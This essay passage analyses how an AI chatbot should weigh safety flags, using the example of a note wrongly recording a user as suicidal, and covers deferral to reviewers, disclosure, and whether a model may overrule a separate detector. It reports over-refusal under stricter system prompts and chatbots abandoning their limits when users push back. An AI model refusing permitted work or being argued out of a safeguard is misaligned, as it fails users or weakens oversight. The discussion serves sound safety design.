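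*Predict Responsibly* (2017) introduced learning to defer, in which a system decides whether to hand a case to a human reviewer based on the reviewer's likely decision as well as its own confidence. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) contrasts this with older methods that use only the model's confidence. A system that learns to defer may keep a case despite low confidence if the reviewer would do no better, and hand one over despite fairly high confidence if the reviewer would do much better.

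For the headache question, a reviewer who sees only the note knows no more than the chatbot, so deferring would only make the user wait. A reviewer who could open the original conversation would quickly find the story. If that took a minute, the loss from deferring on a wrong flag might fall from 15 to 3, and deferring would be the best policy at both 12% and 57%. But the company would need enough staff to answer every flagged user within a minute, and those staff would read many private conversations.

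### Stronger actions need stronger evidence

Bista and colleagues use their conformal thresholds, which rank each new email against known legitimate ones, to choose between four actions:

| Share of legitimate emails at least as suspicious | Action |
|---|---|
| More than 10% | Let the email through |
| More than 1%, up to 10% | Review by an analyst |
| More than 0.5%, up to 1% | Review by a specialist |
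| 0.5% or less | Automatic block that staff can reverse |

A chatbot company could build a similar series of responses, from an offer to talk up to an alert, but it would also have to check the precision of each one. In the running example, even a false-positive rate of 0.5% would affect about 5,000 people a week.

An irreversible action should often wait even when the flag's precision is above break-even, because the chatbot may soon learn more. Suppose a company is considering whether to alert a parent when the chance of danger is 57%. The answer to one more question could raise that chance to 93% or lower it to 12%. If the answer will come within a minute and there is no immediate danger, sending the alert before asking would be a mistake. The chatbot can offer support right away, because an unnecessary offer does little harm.

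*TherapyProbe* (2026) recommends lowering the threshold for crisis detection when a user's history suggests higher risk, and sending patterns of sustained distress to human reviewers. Both ideas make sense if the history is accurate, since someone who was suicidal last week is more likely than most people to be suicidal today. In this case, the history is a note based on a misread short story. The note could justify a kinder tone or an extra question, but it is a poor reason to make an alert easier to trigger.

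### What to tell the user

The chatbot could write: "I have a note suggesting that you were thinking about suicide in an earlier conversation. If that's wrong, please tell me." The user would then know what had been flagged and how to correct it. But at a precision of 12%, about seven in eight people who received this message would learn that a company had wrongly recorded them as suicidal. Some would laugh, while others would be upset or stop confiding in the chatbot.

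The more a flag changes the chatbot's response, the more the chatbot should tell the user about it. If the user gets the dose, the usual warning and a brief offer to talk, the chatbot hardly needs to mention the flag. If it refuses to answer or asks directly about suicide, it should explain why, which also makes a question about suicide seem less strange.

Users should also be able to read such notes whenever they like, but many wouldn't look. In the interviews for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), one participant regularly checked and corrected what AI assistants remembered, while another had never looked. A settings page would help the first person far more than the second. OpenAI's announcement of its safety summaries doesn't mention any way for users to see or correct them.

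Careful wording can help protect the user's privacy. A partner or parent may be reading the same screen, and the word "suicide" could start a conversation the user isn't ready for. The chatbot could instead mention "a safety note from an earlier conversation" and ask whether the user wants to see it.

Disclosure can also help people avoid detection. Learning which words set off the detector could greatly help someone seeking help with a weapon, while learning about the note does little for someone hiding suicidal plans, who can already avoid the subject. A company can keep the trigger secret and still tell the person seeking help with a weapon that it has blocked the request and how to ask for a review. Hiding the block itself is much harder to defend, as the reaction to Anthropic's hidden Fable 5 safeguard showed.

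If the user replies that the note describes a short story, the company can check this against the earlier conversation. A second model or a reviewer should reread that conversation and correct the note if it is wrong. Until then, the system can store the user's explanation with the note. The company shouldn't delete the note merely because the user objects, since that would let anyone erase an accurate warning.

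### Users who lie

People with suicidal plans may deny them. Suppose half of them give a reassuring answer to the chatbot's question, compared with about 91% of people flagged by mistake. After a reassuring answer, the chance that the flag is right falls only from 12% to 7%. That is still above the 2.6% below which ignoring the note becomes best, so the chatbot should continue with the reply that suits both possibilities. It shouldn't reveal dangerous amounts just because the user says everything is fine.

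The objection that users can lie about who they are is much stronger for weapons and fraud. An attacker has every reason to claim to be a student, so the claim is almost no evidence. For these requests, a company should rely on limits on what the model will provide, or on identity checks that are hard to fake. Asking what the user needs can still help an honest user narrow the request. A teacher who needs only a general account of how vaccines work can say so, and the model can give it without relying on their claim to be a teacher.

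### Emergencies

If the user writes that they have already taken too many tablets, the chatbot should immediately tell them to call emergency services. It can ask questions afterwards. This advice does little harm if it is wrong, and the user's own message is better evidence than the note.

Asking first also does more harm when the emergency is less obvious. In the table, asking first is best at 57% partly because a short delay adds little to the loss. If the delay raised the loss on a correct flag from 15 to 24, the reply that suits both possibilities would be better. Deferring to a person would have the same problem unless someone were available at once.

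The risk of delay is a weaker reason to report users to the police or ban them automatically. An urgent report may be justified, but a reviewer can often read the conversation within minutes, and a mistaken report can put someone in danger. A ban rarely needs to happen within seconds, and it doesn't help someone who has taken an overdose.

### Whether a model may overrule a detector

Companies use several layers of safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose a detector and an acting model each catch 90% of true cases and wrongly flag 1% of other users, and their errors are independent. The table compares the results in the running example when either can trigger an action alone and when both must agree.

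| | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either can trigger the action | 1,485 | about 19,900 | 7% |
| Both must agree | 1,215 | about 100 | 92% |

Letting the model cancel flags loses 270 true cases and avoids almost 19,800 wrong flags. This is worthwhile unless acting on a true case does more than about 73 times as much good as a wrong flag does harm. The earlier illustrative ratio for the help-line message was 50, so the model should be allowed to cancel that message. For help with a biological weapon, the ratio could be in the thousands or more, so the model should not be allowed to cancel the flag.

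The errors also may not be independent, because users can argue with the acting model. In *SAFE-Teen*, chatbots more often failed to keep their limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse when the simulated teenager pushed back. A detector that never takes part in the conversation is harder to influence. This is a strong reason not to let the acting model cancel a block on weapons, however persuasive the user is.

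An acting model should be free to respond to danger that the detector missed, even where it can't overrule a flag. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user who agreed with the chatbot Ash on a code of shapes and colours for suicidal feelings. When the user later sent only the code, the detector didn't react, but Ash recognised it and offered crisis resources.

### Fixed rules and judgement

A company can easily audit a rule such as "show the crisis line after every flag" by counting the exceptions. It is much harder to tell whether a model has used good judgement, and two people with the same problem may get different replies. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested how much the instructions matter by giving 13 models the same requests with different system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to a model. They separated a model's ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, called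 d′, from its general reluctance to refuse, called c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests it refuses, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. More detailed instructions lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, so the models refused more requests of both kinds, but d′ hardly changed. A developer who writes a stricter rule may get more refusals from a model that is no better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. The three most advanced models answered only 28 to 30 of the requests, so the result is less certain for them.

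Consistency matters most for bans, alerts and police reports, where similar cases should have similar outcomes and users need a stated reason to appeal against. It matters less for the wording of a reply about headaches. A company can still audit the model's judgement in such replies by running the same conversation with a true note, a false note and no note, then counting how often the model refuses to give the dose or misses a real danger.

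### Flags to weigh and limits to keep

The acting model should treat a flag as a claim about a user or a message and weigh it like other evidence. A limit, however, is a decision about what the model may do, made by people who have accepted that the limit will sometimes block someone harmless.

| Action | What the acting model should do |
|---|---|
| Tone, questions and corrections | Weigh the flag against the rest of the conversation, and drop it if the evidence is against it |
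| Help-line message | Show it unless the flag is clearly wrong |
| Dangerous details about overdoses | Withhold them from everyone, flagged or not |
| Help with biological weapons | Keep the block, tell the user about it and explain how to request a review |
| Bans, alerts and police reports | Leave the decision to a person, and pass on the evidence for and against the flag |

Under the OpenAI policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, a model should refuse a user who clearly states an intention to harm someone, even if it could otherwise provide the information. Suppose the short story had been about a murder, and the note wrongly recorded that the user wanted to kill a neighbour. If the model treated the note as the user's own statement, it might refuse an ordinary question about garden tools. The model should apply this rule strictly to threats it can read in the user's own words, but treat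 a note about a threat as a flag that may be wrong.
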